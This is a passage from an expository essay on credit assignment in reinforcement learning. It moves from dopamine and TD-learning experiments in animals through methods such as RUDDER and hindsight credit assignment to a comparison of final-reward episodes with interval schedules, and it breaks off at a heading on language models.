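The mice that received unannounced water licked less in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. The mice that received announced water licked as much as before, and their dopamine response fell less. The usual measure of contingency can't explain this difference. The retrospective model didn't reproduce it under any of the roughly 21,000 combinations of settings tried.

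TD learning can explain it, because the error at the odour is the value just after it minus the value just before. Unannounced water makes the waiting period between trials more valuable, since water might arrive at any moment, so the odour brings less of an improvement. Announced water comes only after the new odour, so it is further away during the wait and discounting keeps the value of waiting lower. This explanation depends on how the model represents the waiting period. A model that left this period out predicted no change in either group, and one that tracked its timing perfectly predicted a fall in both. The best fit came from a model in which the mouse increasingly expects the next trial. Qian and colleagues chose that representation by hand, but a small neural network that learned from TD errors alone developed a similar one.

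They then connect TD errors to causation. Subtracting the earlier value removes what was expected anyway, and they argue that if the state contains everything relevant, the advantage is the causal effect of an action. This is close to the second identity, but an action's advantage shrinks as the agent comes to favour that action, so the causal difference between two actions is the difference between their advantages. For an agent that picks the good move in the earlier game 90% of the time, this difference is 0.04 − (−0.36), or 0.4.

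Supporters of the retrospective account dispute this interpretation of the experiment. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that mice may treat two odours that precede the same water as partly interchangeable. Every announced reward would then support a general link between odours and water, protecting the original odour's association with water, while every unannounced reward would weaken it. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption to the model, much as the TD account needed the right representation of waiting.

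Another finding is harder for simple TD models to explain. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, dopamine responses to the cue appeared after about 25 trials without reward, but the drop when a reward failed to come appeared only after about 107. In the chain, the drop would develop first or the two would develop together, depending on λ. With λ = 0, the last state's estimate reaches 0.97 after five episodes, so a missing reward would produce a large negative error while the first state's estimate is still 0. With λ = 1, both estimates rise at the same rate. The paper acknowledges that a TD model that learned the timing of the reward separately might fit, but the gradual backward shift alone would not. Drops in dopamine are also harder to measure than rises because the signal starts near its floor, which could account for part of the gap.

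Most of these experiments paired cues with rewards that came regardless of what the animal did, so they provide little evidence about how credit is assigned to actions. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* is more relevant. It reports that the drop in dopamine after a missing reward depended on whether the mouse's own action or the experimenters had caused the omission. This fits a signal that accounts for the animal's own part in the outcome, and the researchers could capture it with TD models that learn action values.

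Animals probably don't update values through TD errors alone. In *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023), researchers recorded dopamine in rats foraging in a maze. As the rats ran towards a reward, dopamine rose in proportion to the value of each location. After a change in reward, these values spread back step by step along the path a rat had taken, as TD learning predicts. Values also changed elsewhere in the maze, which requires some internal model of how places connect. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (Okitsu and Sakai, 2026) combines the two processes in one simulated animal. The animal looks a few steps ahead with a learned model and uses stored TD values for everything beyond. As the stored values gain influence, it becomes less sensitive to devaluation.

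## When learned values fail to carry credit

A critic can give an early action immediate feedback on a reward a thousand steps away only if the state includes everything that affects the rest of the episode and the critic's estimates are accurate. The estimates for early states also have to become accurate before the agent stops taking the actions that lead to the reward.

### Hidden state

*A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses* (Hirata, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the current state doesn't include the earlier choices that determine some rewards. On each trial, a participant touches one of two shapes on a screen. The three pairs are A and B, C and D, and E and F. Touching A rather than B scores a point immediately. Touching C or D scores nothing immediately, but each choice of C earns a point one to five trials later,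 on a trial with E and F, whichever of those two the participant touches. The participant's choices don't affect the order of the trials.

Suppose a one-step TD learner treats the pair on the screen as its state. Choosing C or D brings no immediate reward, and the next pair is drawn from the same possibilities either way. The average value of the next state is therefore the same after both choices, and so is the average TD error. When the point arrives, the learner credits E or F, so it can complete any number of trials without learning that C is better than D.

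One-step TD fails here because the state leaves out the earlier choice. If the state also recorded that C had been chosen and its reward was still to come, choosing C would lead to a state worth one more point, and the TD error would reflect this immediately, despite the delay.

An eligibility trace is another solution, because some of the trace for C remains when the point arrives. Hirata and colleagues simulated learners that multiply their traces by λ on each trial. After two trials, λ = 0.5 leaves 25% of the trace, while λ = 0.01 leaves 0.01%. Both kinds of learner came to prefer A, but only those with the longer trace came to prefer C. The trace also credits every choice made in between, but those choices don't affect the point, so the undeserved credit averages out, as it does in REINFORCE.

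Forty students and researchers at Kyoto University tried the task, with up to 501 trials and no explanation of how it worked. Nearly all of them learned to choose A, but overall they chose C only 49.5% of the time. Nine met the learning criterion of choosing C at least eight times out of ten in two successive blocks. But eight met the same criterion for D, which was never rewarded, so the nine may have done so by chance. Twenty-six developed a preference for E or F, although neither affected the reward. Hirata and colleagues suggest that people tend to credit the action closest in time to a reward.

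Ten new participants received an explanation of the task's structure in advance, but weren't told which shape played which part. All ten met the criterion, after a median of 105 trials. The explanation may have helped by telling them what to remember, in effect giving them a better state. Participants in the main experiment also had little reason to try hard, since they received the same payment whatever they scored.

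People seem to favour immediate feedback over delayed feedback, even when they could use both. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) gave participants immediate and delayed information about rewards that would all arrive at the end of the study. Participants overweighted the immediate information, and this bias grew during the experiment.

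### When records cannot settle credit

When part of the state is hidden, even unlimited data may not show whether an action helps or harms. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) proves this for records that contain only the text so far, the action and the reward.

The proof uses a hidden coin toss, which we can picture as follows. Someone who can see the coin picks option X on heads and option Y on tails, and always succeeds. The record shows the choices and the successes but not the coin. Two different worlds could have produced it:

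| Coin | Option picked | Result | Other option in world 1 | Other option in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | X | Success | Y would fail | Y would succeed |
| Tails | Y | Success | X would succeed | X would fail |

In world 1, X always works and Y works half the time, so choosing X raises the average reward by ½. In world 2, choosing X lowers it by ½. The records from the two worlds are identical, so no learning rule that uses only these records can identify the better option.

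An agent avoids this problem if it chooses at random, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded history. It would sometimes pick X on tails, and its average results would show which option is better overall. According to Zhang, learning from records generally requires that, among cases with the same recorded state, the choice is unrelated to how well either action would have worked and each action has some chance of being chosen. The danger is therefore greatest when a program learns from the records of someone who knew more than the records contain, such as a human expert.

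Experimenters can also measure an action's effect by saving the state before the action, running the episode to its end, then returning to the saved state and trying another action. Zhang shows that the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, provided that both runs use the same policy, time limit and scoring after the action.

How much credit a move deserves depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the earlier game, the good move is worth 0.4 more than the bad one, but only 0.2 more than choosing between them with equal probability. Credit also depends on how the agent plays afterwards, since a strong opening may be worth little to an agent that can't follow it up.

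Using the same chance events in both runs leaves the average unchanged, but it can greatly reduce noise. In the earlier example, an action adds 0.1 to a reward and a coin toss adds or subtracts 1. The agent needed around 1,600 trials with independent tosses, but if both runs share the same toss, one pair of runs gives the difference of 0.1 exactly.

Restoring the text of an agent's earlier conversation doesn't necessarily restore the state of its environment. For example, a file the agent has since deleted will still be missing. An experimenter can usually reset a simulator, but a live website or a person's memory is much harder to reset.

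### Critic errors as false rewards

Even if the state contains everything relevant, the critic may misjudge its value. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, a critic that overrates one state by 0.3 gives 0.3 too much credit to the action that leads there and 0.3 too little to the next action. The extra credit acts as a reward for reaching the overrated state. The later shortfall is the same for every action available in that state, so on average it doesn't affect which of them the agent prefers.

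Say the agent can choose between two doors. The left one leads to a state with a true value of 0.5, but the critic estimates it at 0.8. The right one leads to a state with a true value of 0.6, which the critic estimates correctly. The TD error is 0.2 higher for the left door, although the right door is better by 0.1. Until something corrects the critic, more training makes the agent's behaviour worse.

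A longer trace reduces the false reward to 0.3 × (1 − λ), or 0.03 at λ = 0.9, because the action that led into the overrated state now receives part of the later penalty. But a critic that overrates one state will often overrate similar states nearby. If it overrates each of the next ten states by 0.3, the penalty arrives ten steps later, and the false reward is 0.3 × (1 − λ^10), or about 0.20. Only λ = 1 always removes the false reward completely, but it brings in all the noise in the full return.

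This also explains why a wrong critic does harm even though reward shaping can be harmless. Shaping leaves the agent's preferences unchanged as long as the learning rule includes all the added terms, but a short trace drops the later ones.

Experience can correct the critic if the agent keeps visiting the overrated state. With complete returns and a step size of 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of the error on average. After 11 visits, the left door no longer has a higher estimated value than the right one. The correction takes longer if the critic bootstraps from other overrated states. A neural network that generalizes badly may overrate new states as fast as experience corrects the old ones.

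An agent that seeks out high estimates also tends to choose the actions that the critic overrates most. Suppose ten options are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The option with the highest estimate is then overrated by about 0.15 on average. Zhang therefore treats a critic's output as a prediction, and counts it as evidence about an action's effect only after checking it against what happens when the episode continues.

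### The race between values and the policy

The critic may also become accurate too late, after the agent has stopped picking up the key that leads to the reward. Suppose an agent starts each episode by choosing between a coin worth 0.5 immediately and a key that always leads to a reward of 1 after 1,000 steps. The agent learns from one-step TD errors with γ = 1, and all the critic's estimates start at zero. At first, the agent takes each object half the time.

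The reward's value must propagate back 1,000 steps, and it moves back one step in each episode in which the agent picks the key. Meanwhile, the agent learns to take the coin. With the logistic policy used earlier and a policy learning rate of 0.1, the agent picks the key only about 2% of the time after 1,000 episodes. By then it has picked the key fewer than 100 times, so the value has moved less than a tenth of the way. Because the agent picks the key ever more rarely, the value practically never gets all the way back.

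Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) used delays like this as the main argument for their method in *RUDDER*. They proved that if all estimates start at zero, a state i steps before the end gets its first update no earlier than episode i, and that this update is α^(i+1) times the reward. A trace with λ below 1 also shrinks exponentially with distance. They concluded that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay.

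That conclusion is too strong for a fixed sequence of states and a constant learning rate. In the earlier ten-state chain, the first state's estimate reached 0.5 after 19 episodes, and with 20 states it takes 39 episodes. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) likewise reports that one-step TD needs a number of episodes proportional to the delay and a number of updates proportional to the square of the delay.

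The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain if the learning rate falls as 1/n, where n is the number of updates a state has had. The first state of the ten-state chain would then need roughly 9,000 episodes to reach a value of 0.5, and the first state of a 20-state chain would need about 190 million. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed sequence with a constant learning rate is an easier case, and say that their argument concerns agents that take varying routes. For the agent with the key and the coin, learning is already too slow when the growth is linear.

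### Redistributing the return

RUDDER moves the final reward to the steps that made it more or less likely. If every episode keeps the same total reward, every policy keeps the same expected return, so the best policies stay the same. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves the corresponding result for tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state.

The ideal redistribution gives each action an average reward of

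r_t = q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_(t−1), a_(t−1))

where q is the action value under the original final reward. After any action, the expected sum of later redistributed rewards is then zero. The agent can learn how good the action is by averaging the reward that immediately follows it, however long the episode.

Suppose there is no coin and the agent picks up the key half the time. The expected return is 0.5 before the choice, 1 after picking up the key and 0 after leaving it. The redistributed rewards are 0.5 at the start, then +0.5 for picking up the key or −0.5 for leaving it, and 0 for the remaining steps. They add up to 1 in a successful episode and 0 in a failed one.

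An exact critic's TD errors would give the key much the same credit. RUDDER differs mainly in how it learns the predictions. It uses completed episodes to train a neural network with memory, which predicts the final return at every step from everything that has happened so far. The change in the prediction becomes the reward for that step. Values don't have to propagate backwards one state at a time, and the network can store that the agent picked up the key even if later states don't show it.

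Prediction errors turn into false rewards here too. If an action has no effect but the prediction rises by 0.05, the action gets a reward of 0.05. The method pays any remaining difference from the true return at the end of the episode, which keeps the total correct but brings back some delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose a long short-term memory network partly because its stored information tends to stay the same unless something important happens, so its predictions should fluctuate less. They still list false rewards and trouble with very long sequences among the method's limitations.

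On three small artificial tasks, RUDDER learned significantly faster than all the methods it was compared with, including TD(λ). The results on 52 Atari games were less decisive. RUDDER achieved higher final scores than the standard policy-gradient baseline on 29 games and lower scores on 23, a split that chance could easily produce. The improvement was greater on four games selected for their long delays. The predictor processed the games in chunks of 500 frames, so these experiments don't show that it can handle much longer episodes.

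Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpikeCredit* that many ways of redistributing credit among the steps fit the same final outcome, and that a late reward cannot restore information the agent failed to keep. Comparing many varied episodes can rule out most of these divisions, as REINFORCE does on average, but a predictor trained on little data needs assumptions to select among them. SpikeCredit uses cues from the agent's own movement, which is reasonable for a walking robot but would be of little use in chess.

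*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* instead estimates credit by simulating what would have happened after different actions. It reports that the number of real episodes needed no longer grows with the delay, but the number of simulations does. This could be worthwhile when simulation takes little compute, but an agent can use the method only if it can return to an earlier state or model that state accurately.

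### Hindsight credit

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, started from the outcome and asked how likely it makes each earlier action. They compare h(a|s, y), the probability that the agent took action a in state s given that it later reached outcome y, with the policy's original probability π(a|s). By Bayes' rule,

h(a|s, y) / π(a|s) = P(y|s, a) / P(y|s)

The ratio is above 1 if the action makes the outcome more likely, below 1 if it makes it less likely, and 1 if the action is irrelevant. Unlike a trace, the ratio doesn't decline just because time has passed.

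In the game where the good move wins 80% of the time and the bad one 40%, an agent that picks each move half the time wins 60% of its games. It played the good move in two-thirds of the wins, so the ratio for that move is (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3. Multiplying the ratio by the overall chance of winning gives the action value, 4/3 × 0.6 = 0.8. The bad move has a ratio of 2/3, which gives an action value of 0.4.

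The agent can therefore learn about both moves from every win. Whichever move it played, it credits the good one with 4/3 − 1 = 1/3 and the bad one with −1/3. A loss changes nothing because its reward is 0. Since 60% of games are wins, the credits average +0.2 and −0.2, which are the moves' true advantages. An irrelevant action gets zero credit in every game, whereas REINFORCE gives it zero credit only on average.

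Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the idea on a task in which the first choice decided the final result, but all the states in between looked the same. A method that bootstrapped from those states failed to learn. Learning from complete returns worked, but it got worse when random rewards along the way added noise. Hindsight credit based on the final state performed best under this noise. In another task, the state-based version failed because the agent couldn't observe which state it had reached, while a version based on the return still helped.

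The agent also has to learn h from experience, and small errors have a large effect for rare actions. If π is 0.01, an error of 0.01 in h changes the ratio by 1, which is the difference between an irrelevant action and one that doubles the chance of success. The true h changes whenever the policy does. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) listed learning h from limited data as an open problem.

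*GraphHCA* (2026) avoids learning h separately, but only by assuming that each action leads to one predictable next state and that this state contains everything relevant to success. The ratio is then the chance of success from the next state divided by the chance from the current one, which are the same two values a critic estimates. Under these assumptions, hindsight credit needs accurate values, as TD learning does, and hidden state can cause errors in both.

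Language models have too many possible actions to list, so *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) approximates the exact ratio using the model's own probabilities. *TreeHCA* (2026) points out that the original identities require exact probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't extend to approximate versions.

A related method treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. If a robot told to fetch a cup picks up a plate, the program can learn from the episode as if the instruction had been to pick up the plate. An exact correction for the changed goal multiplies together one probability ratio for every step so far. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained models that control robots, the median product was about 2 × 10^(−12), and 16.6% of the products were too small for the computer to distinguish from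 zero. The researchers instead used only the current step's ratio, which had a median of 0.94, and accepted some bias. Harutyunyan and colleagues' ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't multiply across steps, but it requires the agent to learn how a distant outcome depends on a single early action.

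## Whether a final reward resembles an interval schedule

On an interval schedule, pressing the lever faster soon earns almost no extra reward, and rats trained on one often lose goal-directed control. A task can have a late reward or a reward that barely increases with extra effort, either one without the other. A long episode with one final reward can still look like an interval schedule, because no single action seems to change the result much. To compare the two, we first need a feedback function for episodes.

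### What stands in for response rate

A feedback function relates a rate of responding to a rate of reward, but an agent in an ordinary episode has no rate of responding because it takes exactly one action per step. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006) noted in *Tonic dopamine* that almost all applications of reinforcement learning to animal behaviour had dealt with separate trials, where the only choice is between actions such as pressing the left or the right lever. Free-operant experiments mainly measure how fast an animal responds, which those models left out.

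In an episode, either speed or accuracy can take the place of response rate. Speed is measured as the share of steps that bring the agent closer to the end of the task. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are good, which we call f and assume for simplicity to be the same at every step. The episode's feedback function then gives the expected final reward for each value of f.

If f rises slightly at all n choices, the expected reward rises by the sum of the effects of the individual choices, so

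slope of the feedback function = n × average effect of one choice

where the effect of a choice is the difference in expected reward between making it well and making it badly. A flat feedback function therefore means that the average action has little contingency. It also means that learning is slow, because the average REINFORCE update for a choice is f(1 − f) times its effect.

The tasks below all depend on how many of the agent's choices are good. In some of them the agent gets a reward of 1 if at least m of its n choices are good, and nothing otherwise. A single choice then matters only if exactly m − 1 of the others are good, which has a probability of

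C(n−1, m−1) · f^(m−1) · (1 − f)^(n−m)

Here C(n−1, m−1) is the number of ways to pick m − 1 choices from n − 1. A ten-step lock requires ten good choices out of ten. A ten-step corridor with a 100-step limit requires ten forward steps out of 100. The pass-or-fail version of the score task requires 51 good choices out of 100, while the original version gives one point for each good choice.

| Share of good choices | Lock: effect of one choice | Pass mark of 51: effect of one choice | Corridor: effect of one choice | Total score: effect of one choice |
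|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | one in a billion | practically zero | 0.13 | 1 point |
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.08 | practically zero | 1 point |
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.013 | practically zero | 1 point |
| 90% | 0.39 | practically zero | practically zero | 1 point |

All four tasks give their only reward at the end of the episode. As accuracy increases, however, the effect of one choice grows in the lock task, stays constant in the total-score task, and rises and then falls to zero in the other two.

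### A ten-step lock

At each of the lock's ten steps the agent picks one of two options, and it gets the reward only if all ten picks are right. With accuracy f, its chance of success is q = f^10. The correlation between a right choice at any one step and the reward is

ρ = √[ q(1 − f) / (f(1 − q)) ]

In the lock, the correlation between one choice and the reward is about 0.03 at 50% accuracy, 0.11 at 70% and 0.24 at 90%. As accuracy approaches 100%, it approaches 0.32, the same as the correlation between one choice and the total in a score task with ten choices. Practice therefore raises the correlation in the lock, whereas it can lower the correlation a rat experiences between pressing and reward by making its pressing steadier.

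A learner may experience a low correlation between an action and reward because it has too little data, but here the action's true effect is also small. The right first choice leads to reward only if the other nine choices are also right, so at 50% accuracy on those nine, it raises the chance of reward by 0.5^9, or about 0.002. At 90% accuracy, the increase is 0.9^9, or about 0.39.

Suppose the agent picks at random and has an exact critic. The chance of success is about 0.001 at the start, 0.002 after a correct first choice and zero after a wrong one. The TD error is therefore about +0.001 or −0.001. It arrives immediately and has no noise, but the two options still differ by only 0.002.

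REINFORCE without a critic or baseline gives the same average update as it does with the exact critic. With the logistic policy used earlier, and leaving out the learning rate, the parameter for the first choice moves by 0.5 in the one episode out of 1,024 that succeeds and doesn't move in the others. With the exact critic, it moves by about 0.0005 in every episode. The critic is valuable because it makes progress steady, but it doesn't make progress faster on average.

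The first choice becomes more closely linked to the reward as the agent improves at the later steps. If the agent masters the other nine, the first choice determines whether it gets the reward. The last step is the natural one to learn first, because the tenth choice determines the reward once the first nine are right. At 50% accuracy, however, the agent makes the first nine choices correctly in only one episode out of 512. Averaged over all episodes, the first and last choices have the same effect of 0.002, but the last choice's effect is concentrated in the few episodes where the first nine were right and it has an effect of 1. A critic can identify these episodes if the state shows that every earlier choice was right. Because no choices come before the first, its effect is 0.002 in every episode.

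The lock's feedback function is nearly the reverse of an interval schedule's. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% increases the chance of success from 0.001 to 0.006, while raising accuracy from 90% to 100% increases that chance from 0.35 to 1. A beginner at the lock gains little from a small improvement, just as a rat that already presses fast gains little from pressing slightly faster. But the beginner will gain more from each further improvement, unlike the rat, whose gains will keep shrinking.

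Researchers use harder versions of the lock to test exploration. In *PC-PG* (2020), nine of the ten actions at each step lead to a dead state the agent can't recover from, so a random agent reaches the high reward with probability 10^(−H), where H is the number of steps. According to *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), policy optimization and other greedy methods easily fail on such a task unless they explore strategically.

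Some versions of the lock also penalize right steps, and even an exact critic can then lead the agent to fail. The agent in *PC-PG* loses 1/H for every right step and nothing for entering the dead state. If the ten-step lock with two options uses this rule and gives a final reward of 5, a right first choice at 50% accuracy leads to expected penalties of about 0.20 and an expected final reward of about 0.01. The wrong choice leads to zero, so an exact critic correctly values it about 0.19 higher. The right choice is better only when accuracy at the later steps exceeds about 75%. Below that, an agent that follows its exact values will learn to enter the dead state early, because those values describe its present policy.

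A discount can have a similar effect. In *Hybrid RL* (2022), the agent gets a reward of 0.1 when it leaves the good states and 1 if it stays in them to the end. If we use these rewards in the lock with two options, the right first choice is still better by about 0.002 at 50% accuracy and γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, the wrong choice is slightly better, because a right choice usually just delays a mistake and its reward of 0.1.

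### A corridor with time to spare

In the corridor, the agent either moves forward or wastes a step, and it gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the end within 100 steps. It needs only 10, so it can waste 90 and still get the reward. The table shows how its reward depends on its speed. In the last column, a new episode starts as soon as the previous one ends.

| Share of steps that go forward | Chance of reward | Value at the start with γ = 0.99 | Rewards per 100 steps |
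|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.998 | 0.62 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 10 |

Without discounting, the agent gains almost nothing by moving forward more than 20% of the time. This part of the curve resembles an interval schedule, but the resemblance does not hold at low speeds. An animal that presses once a minute on a one-minute interval schedule still earns about half the available food, while an agent that moves forward on 5% of its steps reaches the end of the corridor only 3% of the time.

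Even an exact critic can't train an undiscounted agent to finish quickly when plenty of time remains. The value of every position is then practically 1, both before and after a wasted step, so the TD error is practically zero. If the agent needs ten more steps and has only ten left, wasting one loses the whole reward, and the critic's estimates will reflect this as long as the state includes the time remaining. But an agent that moves at a reasonable speed almost never runs that short of time, so it can keep wasting steps however long it trains.

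With discounting at γ = 0.99, an agent that otherwise walks straight to the end loses 1% of its value for each wasted step, because every reward ahead of it arrives one step later. For an agent that wastes half its steps, going forward is worth about 2% more than waiting, because it saves two steps on average. The TD error now favours speed immediately, but speed still matters much less than on a ratio schedule. Going from half speed to full speed raises the value by about 10%, whereas doubling the responses on a ratio schedule doubles the reward.

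The designer can also count rewards per step over many episodes. If each new episode starts at once, an agent that always reaches the end of the corridor in time earns one reward for every ten forward steps. This is a fixed ratio of ten, and doubling the agent's speed doubles its reward rate. If each episode instead has a fixed slot of 100 steps and the agent must wait for the next slot, it earns one reward per slot at almost any speed, much as on an interval schedule. Whether the corridor resembles a ratio or an interval schedule therefore depends on when the next episode starts and whether the agent's objective extends beyond the current one.

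Even at its flattest, the corridor lacks one property of an ordinary interval schedule. A rat that pauses on an interval schedule raises the chance that its next press will pay. An agent that pauses in the corridor gains nothing by it. The closer comparison is the regulated-probability schedule that Pérez and colleagues used, in which the chance of reward for the next press is

P = t/(T·m)

where t is the total length of the last m pauses between presses and T is the scheduled interval between rewards. Suppose that T is 60 seconds, m is 50 and a rat pauses for 2 seconds each time. Its next press has a 3.3% chance of earning food. One pause of 30 seconds raises this to only 4.3%, compared with about 40% on an ordinary interval schedule. The pause stays in the record for 50 presses and raises the chance of food by the same small amount for each, so it earns about half a pellet in all, but it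 makes no single press much more likely to pay.

### A score with a pass mark

If the agent receives its total score as its final reward, each good choice adds one point, whether the agent is a beginner or an expert. This is a ratio schedule with accuracy in place of response rate. An exact critic shows this effect immediately.

With a pass mark of 51, the chance of passing rises with accuracy along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. An agent passes about 2% of the time at 40% accuracy, 46% at 50% accuracy, and 97% at 60% accuracy. At 70% accuracy, it fails about twice in 100,000 episodes. Below the pass mark, the task is like the lock, since each good choice is worth more as the others improve. Above it, further improvement adds little, as in the flat part of an interval schedule.

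At 70% accuracy, a single choice decides the result only about twice in 100,000 episodes. The agent still makes 30 bad choices per episode, but correcting any one of them barely changes its expected reward. The exact critic therefore gives each of these choices a TD error close to zero, and REINFORCE gives them an average update close to zero. If the reward were the total score, the agent would gain one point for each error it corrected.

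Discounting encourages an agent to hurry only if its actions affect when the reward arrives, as they did in the corridor. Here, every episode has exactly 100 choices, so the reward for passing arrives at the same time whatever the agent does. At γ = 0.99, discounting multiplies the value of both options at the first choice by 0.37, which shrinks the gap between them by the same factor.

### Separating timing from payoff

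We can test whether a feature of a task comes from the reward's timing or from its payoff by changing one and keeping the other fixed. In the score task, the designer could give each point immediately or give the total at the end. With γ = 1, each choice is worth one point under both arrangements, and the feedback function is the same straight line. However, delaying the reward makes the value of each choice harder to learn.

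The payoff can change while the timing stays the same. A pass mark leaves the single reward at the end of the episode but flattens the payoff curve for a competent agent. In the corridor, the designer could replace the reward of 1 with 1 minus 0.01 for each step taken. The agent would still receive one reward, on reaching the end, but each wasted step would reduce that reward by 0.01, even without discounting. Interval schedules, by contrast, have a flat curve even though the food can follow the press immediately.

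The lateness of a final reward therefore causes delay and much of the noise, and an exact critic can remove both. The payoff rule causes small effects, which no critic can enlarge. Timing and the payoff rule overlap when the agent can change the episode's length and the objective penalizes time, because timing then affects the payoff.

A long episode with one final reward does not inherently resemble an interval schedule. It becomes similar when the agent can succeed without full effort and earns no extra reward for doing better than necessary. Pass-or-fail rewards make this more likely, particularly once the agent succeeds most of the time.

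### Simulated agents on ratio and interval schedules

Agents that can choose how fast to respond offer a check on this comparison, because they can work on actual ratio and interval schedules. *How fast to work*, by Niv, Daw and Dayan, simulates a rat that chooses an action and its latency, τ, the time it will take to complete the action. The rat can press a lever, poke its nose into the food tray to collect a pellet, or do something else, such as groom itself. Acting quickly takes effort, which carries a penalty of K/τ, where K is a constant. Acting slowly gives up reward the rat could have earned in that time, a loss of τ·r, where r is the average reward it earns per second after subtracting its effort.

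On a ratio schedule, waiting doesn't change the chance that the next press will pay, so the agent should slow down until the effort it saves by waiting a little longer equals the reward it gives up:

K/τ² = r, or τ = √(K/r)

On a random interval schedule, waiting also makes it more likely that food has become available. If T is the average interval and ΔV is the difference in value between having food in the tray and not having it, the condition becomes

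K/τ² + (ΔV/T)·e^(−τ/T) = r

The extra term is a benefit of waiting, so the best latency is always longer than √(K/r).

A simplified case without eating time or collection costs shows the size of the difference. Let a pellet be worth 1 and K be 0.05. On a ratio of 10, the agent does best by pressing once a second, which earns 0.10 pellets per second and loses 0.05 to effort. On a random interval of 10 seconds, it does best by pressing every 2.9 seconds, which earns 0.087 and loses 0.006. Pressing once a second on the interval schedule would earn about 10% more food for more than eight times the effort.

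Niv and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation. They calculated the optimal values for each schedule, rather than training an agent by trial and error, and had the agent choose mostly by those values. It pressed at a steady rate on a ratio schedule of 10, and considerably more slowly on an interval schedule with the same times between rewards. In effect, these agents had an exact critic, and its accurate values led them to slow down when speed brought little benefit. Accurate values also did not make the undiscounted agent hurry through the corridor.

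The penalty τ·r acts like discounting in the corridor, and Niv and colleagues report that an exponentially discounted version of their model gives the same qualitative results. The penalty depends on how much reward the agent could get elsewhere, so a hungrier agent, which values food more, does everything faster, including grooming. *Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks* uses a simplified form of the same effort penalty and gives a similar explanation for why animals on interval schedules stop speeding up as rewards become more frequent. Beyond some point, the extra effort of responding faster outweighs the benefit.

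The regulated-probability schedule is a problem for this account. It gives the same number of rewards per minute at any steady speed, so an agent with exact values and a record of its last 50 pauses should press very slowly to save effort. Rats on this schedule pressed about as fast as rats on a ratio schedule. An agent whose state left out the earlier pauses would also press that fast, because each press would appear to have a roughly fixed chance of reward. Rats may therefore respond to the chance of reward at each press, without learning that their steady speed doesn't affect the overall reward rate. If so, even a perfectly flat feedback function needn't make a learner slow down. The simulations match animal behavior only in broad outline, as Niv and colleagues did not fit the model's parameters to data.

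How fast an agent responds is also separate from whether it has formed a habit. Niv and colleagues intended their model to describe habitual control. They point out that if a habitual agent, such as a rat, has learned to press for food and then becomes thirsty instead of hungry, it can change its overall speed at once but needs new experience to redirect its choices towards water. The equations don't restrict this limitation to interval schedules, so an agent that chooses by stored values alone should have the same limitation after training on a ratio schedule.

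*Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* (Yamada and Toda, 2023) does produce a difference between the schedules, by adding an assumption about how behaviour is organized. Its agent has many possible responses, learns a value for each transition from one response to another, and forms links between responses according to these values. To act, the agent picks a target response and takes the shortest route to it through the links. A lever press with many links is on the route to almost all other responses, so the agent keeps pressing even after the food has lost its value.

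Interval training produced more of these links than ratio training, and more lever pressing after devaluation. On an interval schedule, a press is most likely to be rewarded after the agent has spent time doing something else, so transitions from other responses to the lever gain value. On a ratio schedule, a press that follows another press is just as likely to be rewarded, so the agent learns to press in long runs. The agents form habits because the interval schedule rewards pausing, which neither the corridor nor the pass mark does.

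Yamada and Toda then used two combined schedules to separate the effect of pausing from the effect of pressing faster. One has an interval followed by a short ratio, so faster pressing earns little extra food and pausing doesn't help. The other has a ratio followed by an interval, so faster pressing earns more food and a pause before the last press still helps. If habits come from a weak correlation between press rate and reward rate, as Dickinson proposed, the schedule that ends with a ratio should produce them. In the simulations, the schedule that ends with an interval produced them instead. Nobody had tried the experiment on animals when Yamada and Toda published.

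Their model also reproduces the finding that training with two levers for different foods protects against habit, a finding that had seemed to rule out an explanation based on pauses. But the model does so partly because the agent can turn to the other lever, whose food is still valuable. Kosaki and Dickinson's rats stayed sensitive to devaluation even with only one lever present during the test, so their result still counts somewhat against that explanation.

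Other models leave open how much the schedule contributes to habit formation. Okitsu and Sakai trained their simulated animal on a random interval schedule of 30 seconds, with no ratio schedule for comparison. The animal became less sensitive to devaluation because it learned long-term values more slowly than the effects of single steps, an explanation that does not obviously require an interval schedule. In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) question whether learned values are the right basis for habits, since psychologists have traditionally thought of a habit as behaviour that a stimulus can trigger directly. If simple repetition builds habits, animals should form stronger ones on ratio schedules, because they press more. Such an account therefore needs another factor to explain why interval schedules produce habits more readily.

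How closely a final reward resembles an interval schedule therefore depends on which property of interval schedules causes habits. If the cause is the flat payoff, an agent that easily passes its task is in a similar position to a rat trained on an interval schedule. If the cause is the reward for pausing, the resemblance is superficial. The experiment with the two combined schedules could help show which explanation is right.

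## Language models trained on one final reward

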